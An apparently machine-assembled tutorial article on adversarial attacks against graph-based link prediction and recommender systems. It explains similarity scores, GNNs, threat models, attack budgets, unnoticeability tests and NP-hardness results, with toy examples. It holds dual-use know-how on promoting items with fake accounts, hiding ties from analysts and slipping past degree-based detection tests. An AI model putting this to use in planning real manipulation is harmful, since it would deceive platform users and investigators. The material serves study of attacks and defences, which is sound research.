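# Adversarial manipulation of graphs in link prediction and recommendation

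## Link prediction, recommendation and the graph they read

Link prediction is the task of estimating which connections in a network are missing from the record or likely to form soon. Social platforms use it to suggest friends, biologists use it to choose which protein interactions to test in the lab, and investigators can use it to infer undisclosed ties between suspects. Recommendation, the ranking of products, films or posts for each user, is the same task on a network that links users to items. Both rely on data that outsiders contribute to. Adversarial manipulation means altering that data to change the predictions. For example, a seller might open fake accounts to promote a product, or a gang member might delete a few online friendships to hide another one.

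### Nodes, edges and the observed graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. The running example is a friendship network with six people as nodes and six friendships as edges. Ana is friends with Ben and Cleo. Dan is friends with Ben, Cleo and Finn. Cleo is also friends with Eve.

A node's neighbours are the nodes it shares an edge with, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. Cleo and Dan have degree 3, Ana and Ben have degree 2, and Eve and Finn have degree 1. Software often stores the graph as an adjacency matrix A, a square table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. With the names in alphabetical order, Ana's row is 0 1 1 0 0 0. This format is useful because multiplying the matrix by itself counts the routes between nodes. The entry for Ana and Dan in A² is 2, since they are joined by two routes of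 two steps, one through Ben and one through Cleo. A³ counts three-step routes in the same way.

If a graph records six friendships among six people, nine of the 15 possible pairs have no edge, but some of those nine may still be friends. Singh, Van Kleunen and Clauset (2025), in *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks*, formally distinguish the true network, with edge set E, from the observed graph, which holds only part of E. The predictor has to pick out the missing edges from all the unlinked pairs. Lü and Zhou (2010), in *Link Prediction in Complex Networks*, point out that the observed graph can also contain links that do not exist in the true network.

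### Scores from shared neighbours

The simplest link predictors give each unlinked pair a similarity score and rank the pairs by it. Write N(x) for the neighbours of x and k(z) for the degree of z. Five scores recur throughout the literature:

- Common neighbours: |N(x) ∩ N(y)|, the number of neighbours that x and y share.
- Jaccard: |N(x) ∩ N(y)| / |N(x) ∪ N(y)|, the shared neighbours as a fraction of all the neighbours either node has.
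- Adamic–Adar: the sum of 1/log k(z) over the shared neighbours z.
- Resource allocation: the sum of 1/k(z) over the shared neighbours z.
- Katz: β·r₁ + β²·r₂ + β³·r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ are the numbers of routes of one, two and three steps between x and y, and β is a small number that discounts long routes. In matrix form this is (I − βA)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. The sum stays finite only if β is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A.

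Ana and Dan share two of their three distinct neighbours (Ben and Cleo, but not Finn), so their Jaccard score is 2/3. Ben has degree 2 and Cleo has degree 3, so Ana and Dan's resource-allocation score is 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83. The table also includes two other unlinked pairs involving Ana, and uses natural logarithms for Adamic–Adar and β = 0.1 for Katz.

| Score | Ana–Dan | Ana–Eve | Ana–Finn |
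|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Adamic–Adar | 2.35 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Resource allocation | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Katz | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

Adamic–Adar and resource allocation both give less weight to shared neighbours that have many links, because two people who share an obscure friend seem more likely to know each other than two people who both know a celebrity. In *Why Weighting Matters*, Shi and Meyer (2026) derived the best weights for a geometric model that scatters nodes over a disc in hyperbolic space and links two of them exactly when they lie within a fixed distance. Popular nodes sit near the centre, and the angle between two nodes represents how much they differ. Shi and Meyer grouped shared neighbours by degree, treated each group as a separate noisy estimate of that angle, and solved for the weights that make the combined estimate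 least noisy. For large degrees k, the best weight approaches 1/k, the weight that resource allocation uses. The theorem is about a model, but it is consistent with an earlier comparison by Lü and Zhou of ten such scores on six real networks, in which resource allocation performed best overall.

The zeros in the last column of the table are a serious problem because pairs with the same score can't be ranked against each other. In a map of internet routers with more than ten million node pairs, Lü and Zhou found that 99.59% of the pairs had no common neighbour and most of the rest had exactly one, so the score left nearly all of them tied. Katz separates such pairs because it also counts longer routes, but this takes more computation. Zhang and Zhao (2026) note in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* that methods that use the whole network can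 need work proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, which rules them out for very large networks.

### Embeddings and graph neural networks

Newer predictors learn their scores. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a node, and training aims to give related nodes similar vectors. A graph neural network (GNN) computes embeddings in rounds. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) splits each round into three steps. First, every neighbour of a node contributes a message, typically its current vector multiplied by a table of learned weights. Next, the network merges the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or an average. Finally, it combines the result with the node's own previous vector.

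In a simplified round that only averages neighbors' vectors, suppose Ben starts with (2, 0), Cleo with (2, 2) and Finn with (2, 1). Ana's new vector is the average of Ben's and Cleo's, (2, 1). Dan's is the average of all three, also (2, 1). The pair's score is the inner product of their new vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products: 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The inner product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Ana and Dan score well because they have friends in common, much as before.

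*Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced a graph auto-encoder that works this way, with two rounds and a final function that converts the inner product into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until recorded edges score high and unlinked pairs score low. Because unlinked pairs are far more numerous, Kipf and Welling made each recorded edge count for more, while Bahi's general recipe uses only a sample of the unlinked pairs. Both approaches treat unlinked pairs as true non-links, which is a stopgap because nobody records which people are not friends. The number of rounds also determines how much of the graph the model uses for each node. After two rounds, a node's embedding depends only on what lies within two steps of it.

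### Recommendation as link prediction

Suppose four of the same people go shopping. Ana has bought a tent and a stove; Ben a tent, a stove and a lamp; Cleo a stove and a lamp; and Dan a tent and a kettle. A user-item graph represents these purchases with users on one side, items on the other and an edge for each purchase. The graph is bipartite, meaning that every edge runs between the two sides. Predicting what Ana will buy next means predicting which edge she will add.

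*Graph Convolutional Matrix Completion* (van den Berg, Kipf and Welling, 2017) treats recommendation as link prediction on a graph of users and items. A shop's data is usually a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and ratings in some of the cells. Each filled cell is an edge between a user and an item, labelled with the rating, and filling in the empty cells means predicting the missing edges.

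Shared-neighbour scores can't be used unchanged here, because a user's neighbours are all items and an item's neighbours are all users, so a user and an item never share a neighbour. The shortest informative route between them takes three steps, such as Ana–tent–Ben–lamp. Three routes of that length lead from Ana to the lamp and one leads to the kettle, so a recommender that simply counts them would show Ana the lamp.

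Real recommenders come in several families:

- Neighbourhood methods look for users with similar histories and recommend what those users liked.
- Matrix factorisation gives each user and each item a short vector, fits the vectors so that their inner products match the known ratings, and uses the same products to fill the blanks.
- Random-walk recommenders wander along the edges from a user, returning to the start now and then, and rank items by how often the walk reaches them.
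- GNN recommenders pass vectors along the purchases, so that after a few rounds Ana's embedding contains something of Ben's.

Companies as well as researchers use these systems. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) write in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* that Netflix uses matrix factorisation, and that eBay and Huawei's app store use graph-based recommenders. Bahi describes a GNN at Pinterest trained on a graph with billions of edges.

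### Measuring success: AUC and the hit ratio

To test a link predictor, researchers usually hide some known edges at random and check whether the predictor ranks them above pairs that have no link. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random hidden edge scores higher than a random non-link, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

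Suppose Ana–Dan and Ana–Eve are real friendships missing from the record, and the other seven unlinked pairs are true non-links. Comparing each missing friendship with each non-link gives 14 comparisons. Under common neighbours, the missing friendship scores higher in nine, ties in four and scores lower in one, so the AUC is (9 + 0.5·4)/14, or about 0.79. The results are worse at the top of the list, where Ana–Dan ties for first place with Ben–Cleo, who are not friends. If a platform made only two suggestions, one would be wrong.

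Most real networks are sparse, so non-links vastly outnumber missing links, and *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) argues that this makes AUC a poor guide. Zhang and Zhao improved the AUC of several scores and found that the hit rate at the top of the list did not rise with it. The usual test also samples edges at random, which over-represents popular nodes because they have more edges, so a method that uses only degree can do well. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) demonstrated this effect with 26 methods on 90 graphs. AUC also averages over the whole graph, so in a large network an attack that completely hides one friendship may barely change it.

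Simple scores such as common neighbours can still compete with GNNs, so attacks on them still matter. Singh and colleagues compared GNNs with standard classifiers that use such scores as inputs, on 550 real networks with no data about the nodes. A random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees) had the best AUC on 50.7% of the networks, against 22.4% for the better of two GNNs. When they counted correct guesses at the top of the list instead, the random forest was best on only 3.3%, and no method was best on even a quarter. GNNs do better when the nodes come with data of their own. On the citation network Cora, Kipf and Welling got an AUC of 0.84 from the links alone, no better than older embedding methods, and 0.91 once they added features of the papers.

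Recommender studies mostly report the hit ratio, a term with two meanings. When it measures accuracy, the researcher hides one item that each user is known to like, and the hit ratio is the share of users whose top N recommendations include their hidden item. If three of four users get their hidden item back, the hit ratio is 0.75. *BCFNet* (2021) uses this definition with lists of ten. Many studies rank the hidden item against a small random sample of other items instead of the full catalogue. *Boosting Item-based Collaborative Filtering via Nearly Uncoupled Random Walks* (2019), for example, uses 999 other items. Bahi warns that such sampling can change which method appears to perform best.

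In studies of attacks, the hit ratio is measured for each item. Fang and colleagues define it as the fraction of genuine users whose top N recommendations include the target item. Suppose the route-counting recommender gives each of the four shoppers one recommendation. Ana gets the lamp, Cleo the tent, Dan the stove, and Ben the kettle, the only item Ben lacks. The kettle's hit ratio, HR@1, is therefore 1/4. Unlike a high hit ratio in the accuracy sense, which is good for users, a sudden jump in an item's hit ratio may mean that someone has manipulated the recommender.

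### Who writes the edges

Suppose the kettle's maker opens two fake accounts and uses each to buy a tent, a stove and a kettle. Each fake account adds two three-step routes from Ana to the kettle, one through the tent and one through the stove. The kettle's count rises from 1 to 5 while the lamp's stays at 3, so Ana now sees the kettle and its hit ratio doubles to 1/2. The maker does this with only the access any customer has. The effect could outlast the fake accounts, since Bahi describes a feedback loop in which recommended items attract real purchases and then look even more popular.

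Friendship networks have the same weakness. In *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks*, Zhou, Michalak and colleagues (2018) trace it to the assumption, built into conventional similarity scores, that the observed graph is accurate. But a prediction can expose a relationship that the people in it want to keep private, or keep from the police, and they control many of the edges used to compute the score. Standard accuracy tests don't detect this weakness because they remove edges at random, while a person with something to hide chooses which ones to remove.

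Even in a network of six, the best friendship to drop depends on the predictor. Say Ana and Dan are secretly friends and Ana is willing to drop one public friendship to hide it. Under common neighbours, dropping Ben or Cleo works equally well. Under resource allocation, dropping Ben works better because it lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.33, while dropping Cleo lowers it only to 0.50. In the toy GNN, dropping Cleo lowers the score from 5 to 4, but dropping Ben raises it to 6. Ana would need to know or guess which predictor the platform runs.

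## What attackers want, what they know and how much they may change

To hide the friendship with Dan, Ana had to choose which friend to drop, and the right choice depended on a predictor she might know nothing about. Studies of such attacks therefore start from a threat model, which for graphs specifies the attacker's goal, when the changes are made, what the attacker knows and which changes are allowed. Many of the standard definitions come from work on node classification, in which a model assigns each node a category, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network. They carry over to link prediction and recommendation with little change.

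### Goals

Someone who attacks a link predictor usually wants to hide a real link or create a false one. A spammer, for example, may want the platform to suggest a fake account as a friend. For recommenders, *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) lists push attacks, which promote an item; nuke attacks, which demote one; and random vandalism, which mixes the two until users stop trusting the system. Fang and colleagues study only promotion because an attacker can demote an item by promoting others above it. This works but can take much more work, since pushing an item from first place off a list of ten requires lifting ten others above it.

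Hiding one friendship is a targeted attack, while vandalism is untargeted because it aims to make the whole system worse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the harm they cause. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, an availability breakdown disrupts the service for other users, and a privacy compromise extracts confidential information. Ana's attack is an integrity violation under this scheme, even though her goal is privacy.

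The word "attacker" carries no moral judgement here. It covers a merchant with fake accounts, a criminal group that hides the ties between its members, and a person who hides a relationship from a stalker. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds the examples of fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit, and spammers who create followers to spread fake news. All of them change part of a graph to get a particular output, so the same mathematics describes them all. The same technique can help a person hide from a stalker or a gang hide from the police, and a defence against it can expose either of them.

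### Timing

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph that a trained model uses to make predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. The distinction does not apply to scores such as common neighbours, which are computed directly from the graph without training.

Attackers can poison a recommender with fake accounts because it learns from those accounts' ratings. Fang and colleagues contrast this with profile pollution, which alters a real user's history to change what that user sees. An earlier team polluted profiles on YouTube, Amazon and Google search through cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site in the visitor's name. Fang and colleagues consider such attacks hard to carry out on a large scale.

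Evasion and poisoning are hard to separate on graphs, because the nodes whose categories or links the model has to predict are often in the graph during training. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, therefore considered it unrealistic to assume that the model stays fixed, and retrained it on the altered graph. Retraining doesn't necessarily undo the damage. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, allowed Nettack, the attack from the 2018 study, one change per target on the citation network Cora. A standard GNN misclassified 29.6% of the targets when it stayed fixed and 33.5% when it was retrained on the altered graph. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since retraining alone can change a few predictions.

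### Knowledge

An attacker can know the algorithm, its parameters and the data independently of one another, although studies usually label the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Ana might know that the platform uses Katz scores but not the value of β, or she might know both and still see only her own friends' friendships. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, treats the training data, features, learning algorithm and trained parameters as separate items of knowledge.

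Because one label has to summarise several items, different authors use it differently:

| Label | Algorithm | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (NIST) | known | known | known |
| Grey-box (Fang and colleagues) | known | unknown | known |
| Black-box (Fang and colleagues) | unknown | unknown | known |
| Grey-box (Ngo and colleagues) | unknown | unknown | known |
| Black-box (NIST) | unknown | unknown | unknown |

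Fang and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box, but it knows as much as the attacker Ngo and colleagues describe as grey-box. It knows far more than NIST's black-box attacker, who may only be able to send the system queries and read its answers. Fang and colleagues argue that attackers can usually collect the ratings because they are public, which is plausible for published reviews but less so for clicks and purchases. In *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) say that the studies they reviewed most often assume the attacker knows the complete dataset, which they call impractical. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a parameter p to set the share of the training data that the attacker can read. It also notes that real recommenders may combine several models and change often, which makes their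 exact design hard for outsiders to learn.

White-box studies are still useful because they estimate the worst case. If a predictor holds up against an attacker who knows everything about it, attackers who know less are a smaller threat. However, the estimate depends on the attack tested, since a better-designed attack with the same knowledge might succeed.

An attacker who can't see the real model can train a surrogate, or stand-in, on whatever data is available and use it to plan the changes. If the changes also work on the real system, the attack transfers. *Wild Patterns* distinguishes attackers who know the type of algorithm and lack only the original training data from those who may also have to guess the algorithm. If the system answers queries, the attacker can train the surrogate to imitate its answers. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a method that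 does this with a limited number of queries.

Surrogates also save computation. Zügner and colleagues removed the nonlinear step between the rounds of a two-round GNN, which left a model simple enough to update quickly after each trial change. They planned every attack on this simplified model and then tested the altered graphs on full GNNs, so each experiment also tested whether the attack transferred.

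An attack planned on a surrogate model may not work on the target model. If Ana uses resource allocation as her surrogate, she will drop Ben. This plan also works on a platform that counts common neighbours, but on the toy GNN it makes the hidden friendship easier to predict.

### Permitted changes

An attack can add or delete edges, inject new nodes, or alter the features of existing nodes, such as the text of a profile. Few real attackers can do all of these. Ana can end a friendship alone but needs the other person's consent to start one, and she has no control over the friendship between Ben and Dan. The kettle's maker can open accounts and buy things, but can't delete other customers' purchases. Bahi cautions that many published attacks assume the attacker can rewrite any edge, which a real adversary may not be able to do.

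Researchers express such limits in different ways. Zügner and colleagues name a set of attacker nodes and require every changed edge to touch at least one of them. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, as when Ana edits her own list of friends. In an influencer attack, the target is outside the set. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks several accounts to change the prediction for an account outside the fraudster's control. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) instead marks some pairs of nodes as "fragile". The attacker decides whether an edge joins each fragile pair and cannot change any other pair. To model Ana, a researcher would mark only her two existing friendships as fragile.

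### The attack as an optimisation problem

Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, combine these choices in one formula that covers link prediction as well as node classification. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's problem in an evasion attack, or in an attack on a score that needs no training, is to

maximise R(f_θ(Ĝ)) over all Ĝ in Φ(G).

The symbols have the following meanings:

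- G is the observed graph, which consists of the adjacency matrix A and, if the nodes have data of their own, a table X of their features.
- Ĝ is an altered graph, with adjacency matrix Â and features X̂.
- Φ(G) is the set of all graphs that the attacker is able and allowed to make from G.
- f is the predictor, θ stands for its parameters, and f_θ(Ĝ) is its output on the altered graph.
- R is the attacker's reward, a number that is higher when the output suits the attacker better.

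Only R changes with the goal:

| Goal | Reward R |
|---|---|
| Hide the link between u and v | minus the score of the pair u, v |
| Create a false link between u and v | the score of the pair u, v |
| Promote item t | the hit ratio of t |
| Demote item t | minus the hit ratio of t |
| Degrade the whole system | the total prediction error |

If Ana may delete at most one of her own friendships, Φ(G) has three members: the original graph, the graph without Ana–Ben and the graph without Ana–Cleo. Their rewards with resource allocation as the predictor are −0.83, −0.33 and −0.50, in that order, so the solution is to delete the Ana–Ben friendship.

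A typical Φ(G) contains every graph that satisfies a budget Δ:

‖Â − A‖₀ + ‖X̂ − X‖₀ ≤ Δ.

The notation ‖·‖₀ means the number of nonzero entries, so the left side is the number of changed cells in both tables. Each friendship occupies two cells of the adjacency matrix, one in each person's row. Zügner and colleagues therefore count changes in only one half of the matrix, so that deleting one friendship adds 1 to the total.

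A poisoning attack has two levels, because the parameters now depend on the attacker's changes:

maximise R(f_θ\*(Ĝ)) over all Ĝ in Φ(G), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(f_θ(G′)).

L is the training loss, a measure of the model's error on its training data. G′ is the graph the model trains on, and θ\* denotes the resulting parameters. The formula describes evasion if G′ is the original graph G, and poisoning if G′ is the altered graph Ĝ. In poisoning, the attacker must account for how the model will adapt to each possible change.

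Fang and colleagues write their recommender attack in the same form. The reward is the target item's hit ratio among genuine users. The permitted graphs contain up to m fake users, each of whom rates the target and at most n filler items. Their ratings are whole numbers from 0, which means no rating, to the site's maximum. The recommender computes the hit ratio from both genuine and fake ratings.

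Attackers can rarely solve these problems by trying every option. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs of nodes, and each change adds or removes the edge between one pair. The number of ways to choose 500 pairs has more than 1,700 digits, and in a poisoning attack, an exact search would have to retrain the model for each choice. Zügner and colleagues use a greedy search on their surrogate model. They evaluate each permitted change, make the best one, and repeat until the budget runs out. This is fast, but it can miss changes that work only in combination, so a successful attack may exist even when the search doesn't find one.

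### Comparing budgets

Studies state budgets in different units, and a budget that looks small in one unit can look large in another. Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges. Each edge adds to the degree of two nodes, so the average degree is 20. A budget of 5% of all edges allows 500 changes, which is 25 times the average degree and enough to isolate 25 average nodes. An attacker with a single target of average degree could delete all of the target's 20 edges and connect it to 480 nodes that were not its neighbours.

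A share of all edges is therefore a reasonable budget for an attack on the whole system but a very generous one for an attack on a single node. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also objects that, without a limit for each node, an adversary can typically rewire the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. To prevent this, it combines a global budget with a local one for every node, as does *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025).

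If the attacker may change a fixed number of edges per target, results depend on which targets the researcher picks, because one edge is half of Ana's friendships but a negligible share of a celebrity's. Ngo and colleagues point out that most studies copy the selection method of Zügner and colleagues, which ignores degree and may include too few well-connected nodes. Those nodes are harder to attack, so including too few of them makes attacks look stronger than they are. In their own tests, Ngo and colleagues included the ten highest-degree and ten lowest-degree nodes that the model had classified correctly.

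Even a small local budget can remove the information needed for a correct prediction. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using synthetic graphs with a known edge-generating rule, so they could calculate each node's most likely category. They count a changed graph as adversarial only if the model's prediction changes while the most likely category stays the same. For most nodes, the usual budgets also allowed many graphs in which the most likely category had changed. A model that keeps its old prediction on such a graph looks robust but has failed to account for the changed evidence. The same reasoning applies to links. If Ana deletes all her friendships, no predictor that relies only on the graph can be expected to identify her friendship with Dan, so missing it is not a flaw in the predictor.

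Recommender studies measure the attacker's budget by the number of fake users and the number of ratings each one gives. Fang and colleagues express the number of fake users as a percentage of real ones and normally let each fake user rate ten filler items plus the target. On their film dataset (943 users and 100,000 ratings), 1% means about nine fake users and 99 fake ratings, or 0.1% of all ratings. On their Amazon video dataset (5,073 users and 48,843 ratings), 1% means about 51 fake users and 561 fake ratings, or 1.1% of all ratings, which is roughly 11 times as large a share. A fake user with 11 ratings is much less active than the average real user of the film site, who has 106, but more active than the average user of the video site, who has fewer than ten.

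The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* describes an attack that uses one fake user and relies entirely on a careful choice of items. By contrast, Fang and colleagues note that an attacker with a network of compromised machines could run many accounts. Counting accounts leaves out how much money they cost.

For numerical features, researchers limit the size of an attacker's changes with a norm, a measure of the length of a vector. Suppose an attacker changes 100 features by 0.1 each. The ℓ₀ norm is the number of changed features, 100. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 10. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, 1, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change, 0.1. If the attacker instead changes one feature by 1, all four norms equal 1. An ℓ₂ limit of 1 therefore permits both attacks, an ℓ₀ limit of 1 permits only the second, and an ℓ∞ limit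 of 0.1 permits only the first. *Wild Patterns* also describes box constraints, which keep each feature between a lower and an upper bound so that an attacker can't, for example, enter a negative age.

### Unnoticeability

A platform that notices an attack can reverse it, so many studies also require the altered graph to look normal. People can check this by eye for an image but not for a large graph, so Zügner and colleagues proposed statistical tests.

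Their main test compares the degree distributions of the original and the altered graph. It assumes that degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α), so that most nodes have few edges and a few have very many. The test fits the exponent α three times: to the original degrees, to the altered degrees, and to both sets pooled together. It then computes

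Λ = 2 · [l(original) + l(altered) − l(pooled)],

where l is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted power law matches the data. If one exponent describes both graphs as well as two separate ones do, Λ is close to zero. Zügner and colleagues accept a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This is a very strict limit. Two sets of degrees drawn at random from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time, whereas a conventional test would reject them only 5% of the time.

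A companion test covers features such as the words in a paper. It rejects a new word that has never appeared alongside any of the node's existing words, or has appeared only alongside very common ones. Later work added conditions for injected nodes. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) requires the attack to preserve the graph's homophily, the tendency of neighbours to have similar features, because fake nodes with unlikely neighbours are easy to find and remove.

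Passing the degree test is weak evidence that an attack would escape notice. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree, by repeatedly picking two edges and exchanging their endpoints. In the network of six, replacing Ana–Ben and Cleo–Eve with Ana–Eve and Ben–Cleo leaves everyone with the same number of friends. Λ is zero, so the change passes at any threshold, yet the resource-allocation score for Ana and Dan drops from 0.83 to 0.33. Anyone who compared the lists of friends before and after the attack would see the change at once.

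In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four such measures on Cora: two based on degrees, one on clustering (how often a node's neighbours are also linked to each other) and one on homophily. They had an existing attack propose four times as many edges as its budget allowed, and picked those that disturbed a given measure least. This cut the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of effectiveness. Scores also stayed near zero until the attack had added 5–12% as many edges as the graph originally had, and none of the four reached conventional statistical significance when the added edges were below 10%. By that standard, the 500 changed edges in the example above could go undetected.

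Jo and colleagues then trained a model to score each edge by how likely it is to be part of an attack. It outperformed 11 other methods at finding attack edges in 23 of 28 comparisons. A defender who examines individual edges can therefore detect attacks that barely affect overall statistics. Platforms also have evidence from outside the graph, such as the IP addresses behind new accounts. Fang and colleagues write that attackers respond by registering only a few accounts on each compromised machine, and cite a study in which half of such machines ran fewer than ten accounts.

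## Theory: how hard it is to hide a link in the best way

An attacker who can make more changes than Ana's single deletion can't try every combination. Whether a faster method can find the best combination depends on the score the predictor uses and on which links the attacker wants to hide. Zhou and colleagues settled many of these cases for attackers who only delete edges.

### The attacker's problem

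In their model, an analyst asks whether particular pairs of people are connected and builds the observed graph from the answers. The attacker wants to hide a set H of target links, which the analyst hasn't observed, and can remove at most k of the edges that the analyst would otherwise see. The problem is to

minimise Σ w(u, v) · Sim(u, v), summed over the target links (u, v) in H.

Sim(u, v) is the similarity score after the deletions, and the weight w(u, v) is how much the attacker cares about hiding that link. Deleting an edge means keeping it out of the record, whether by ending a friendship or by silencing a witness to it. *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* (Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik, 2019) gives the example of criminals who intimidate people the police interview.

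The theory covers nine local scores, meaning scores that look no further than the neighbours of the two nodes and those neighbours' degrees. They fall into two classes:

- Common neighbours, Adamic–Adar and resource allocation add up one term for each shared neighbour, and the term depends only on that neighbour's degree.
- Jaccard and five similar scores divide the number of shared neighbours by a quantity that depends on the degrees of u and v themselves. The Salton score, for example, is |N(u) ∩ N(v)| / √(k(u)·k(v)).

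In both classes, the only useful deletions are between a target node and a neighbour it shares with another target node. Other deletions either have no effect or raise the similarity score. If Dan drops Finn, the Jaccard score for Ana and Dan rises from 0.67 to 1, because all their remaining friends are shared. If Cleo drops Eve, the pair's resource-allocation score rises from 0.83 to 1, because Cleo has fewer friends and so counts for more as a shared friend.

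### Why the general problem is hard

Zhou and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for all nine scores, even with the choice narrowed down like this. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and one that did would also solve thousands of other problems for which no such algorithm is known. The proof shows that a fast method for planning the best attack would solve one of these, vertex cover, where the task is to choose at most k nodes of a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen end.

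In the running example, suppose the six friendships are all secret, and the analyst has observed only that all six people know the same barman, Gus. Every secret pair then has one shared neighbour, so its common-neighbours score is 1. To reduce the score for Ana and Ben to zero, the attacker has to delete Ana–Gus or Ben–Gus, and the same applies to the other five pairs. The people who lose their tie to Gus must therefore include at least one member of every secret pair, which makes them a vertex cover of the friendship network. Ana, Cleo and Dan are enough. Two people are too few, because nobody belongs to more than one of the pairs Ana–Ben, Cleo–Eve and Dan–Finn.

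The same translation works for any graph. Each node becomes a person who knows Gus, and each edge becomes a target link. Zhou and colleagues also give each person a private acquaintance and join the acquaintances in a chain, which keeps the network connected after the deletions without giving any target pair a second shared neighbour. A method that could always determine whether k deletions bring the total to zero would therefore solve every vertex-cover problem. Adding a few more nodes extends the proof to the other eight scores. Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* for attackers who want their links to fall in the analyst's ranking.

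### Hiding one link

The problem is easy when there is a single target link and the score is local. Under resource allocation, for example, two people who share three neighbours, of degree 2, 4 and 10, have a score of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10 = 0.85. Each deletion can remove only one of the three terms, so the attacker should remove the largest first. Cutting a tie to the neighbour of degree 2 leaves 0.35, and then cutting one to the neighbour of degree 4 leaves 0.10. Starting with the neighbour of degree 10 would leave 0.75 after one deletion. The same rule is optimal for Adamic–Adar. When the score is the number of common neighbours, the order doesn't matter.

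Under these three scores, either person can cut the tie to a shared neighbour, so Ana can carry out the best attack without Dan's help. That isn't always true in the second class. Suppose u has four neighbours, v has nine, and they share three. Their Salton score is 3/√36 = 0.50. If u drops a shared neighbour, the score falls to 2/√27, or about 0.38, and if v does, it falls to 2/√32, or about 0.35. The hub-depressed score, which divides by the larger of the two degrees, reverses the order. It falls from 0.33 to 0.22 if u acts but only to 0.25 if v does. Zhou and colleagues proved that the best attack on any score in this class uses all k deletions on k different shared neighbours, if there are that many. The attacker only has to decide how many deletions to make on each side, and can try every split.

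For this attack, the attacker needs to know only who the two people's friends are and, for some scores, how many friends those friends have.

The follow-up by Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik found a version of the one-link problem that is hard for the analyst, who can pay to make some observations tamper-proof and has to predict how the attacker will respond. Under common neighbours, the attacker often has many equally good responses, since it can remove each shared neighbour by cutting that neighbour's link to either end. These responses differ in how much they distort the analyst's other predictions. The standard solution concept for such games assumes that the attacker picks the one that is best for the analyst. Zhou and colleagues proved that finding this response is NP-hard for all nine scores, but an attacker who doesn't care about the analyst's other predictions doesn't need to find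 it.

### Hiding a whole group

A gang that wants to hide every tie among its members has many target links, but its problem can also be easy. An outsider who knows S of the members is a shared neighbour for S(S − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose one outsider knows four members and another knows three. Together they add 6 + 3 = 9 to the total common-neighbour score of all pairs of members. If a member deletes the tie to the first outsider, three pairs lose a shared neighbour and this contribution falls to 6. Both outsiders now know three members, so deleting a tie to either one lowers it by two, to 4. A third deletion, at the outsider who still knows three members, lowers it to 2.

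Hiding every possible pair is easier because it only matters how many members break contact with an outsider, not which ones. In the example with Gus, it corresponds to vertex cover on a graph in which every node is joined to every other, where the smallest cover is always all the nodes but one. The general problem is hard because the attacker wants to hide some pairs and not others.

The procedure just described is greedy, and Zhou and colleagues state that it is optimal for all three scores in the first class. This is true for common neighbours and resource allocation, but not always for Adamic–Adar. Suppose one outsider knows three members and nobody else, another knows four members and three other people, and the gang can make two deletions. The total starts at 5.81. The greedy procedure makes one deletion at each outsider and ends at 3.12, while two deletions at the first outsider would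 reduce the total to 3.08. The loss is small, and the optimum is still easy to find. Each outsider's contribution depends only on how many of that outsider's own ties the gang cuts, so dynamic programming can quickly work out the best use of the budget one outsider at a time.

### Katz and commute time: hard for a single link

Scores that use the whole network are harder to attack. The Katz score, for example, counts routes of every length, so any edge on a route between Ana and Dan is a candidate for deletion, and the effect of deleting one depends on which others are already gone.

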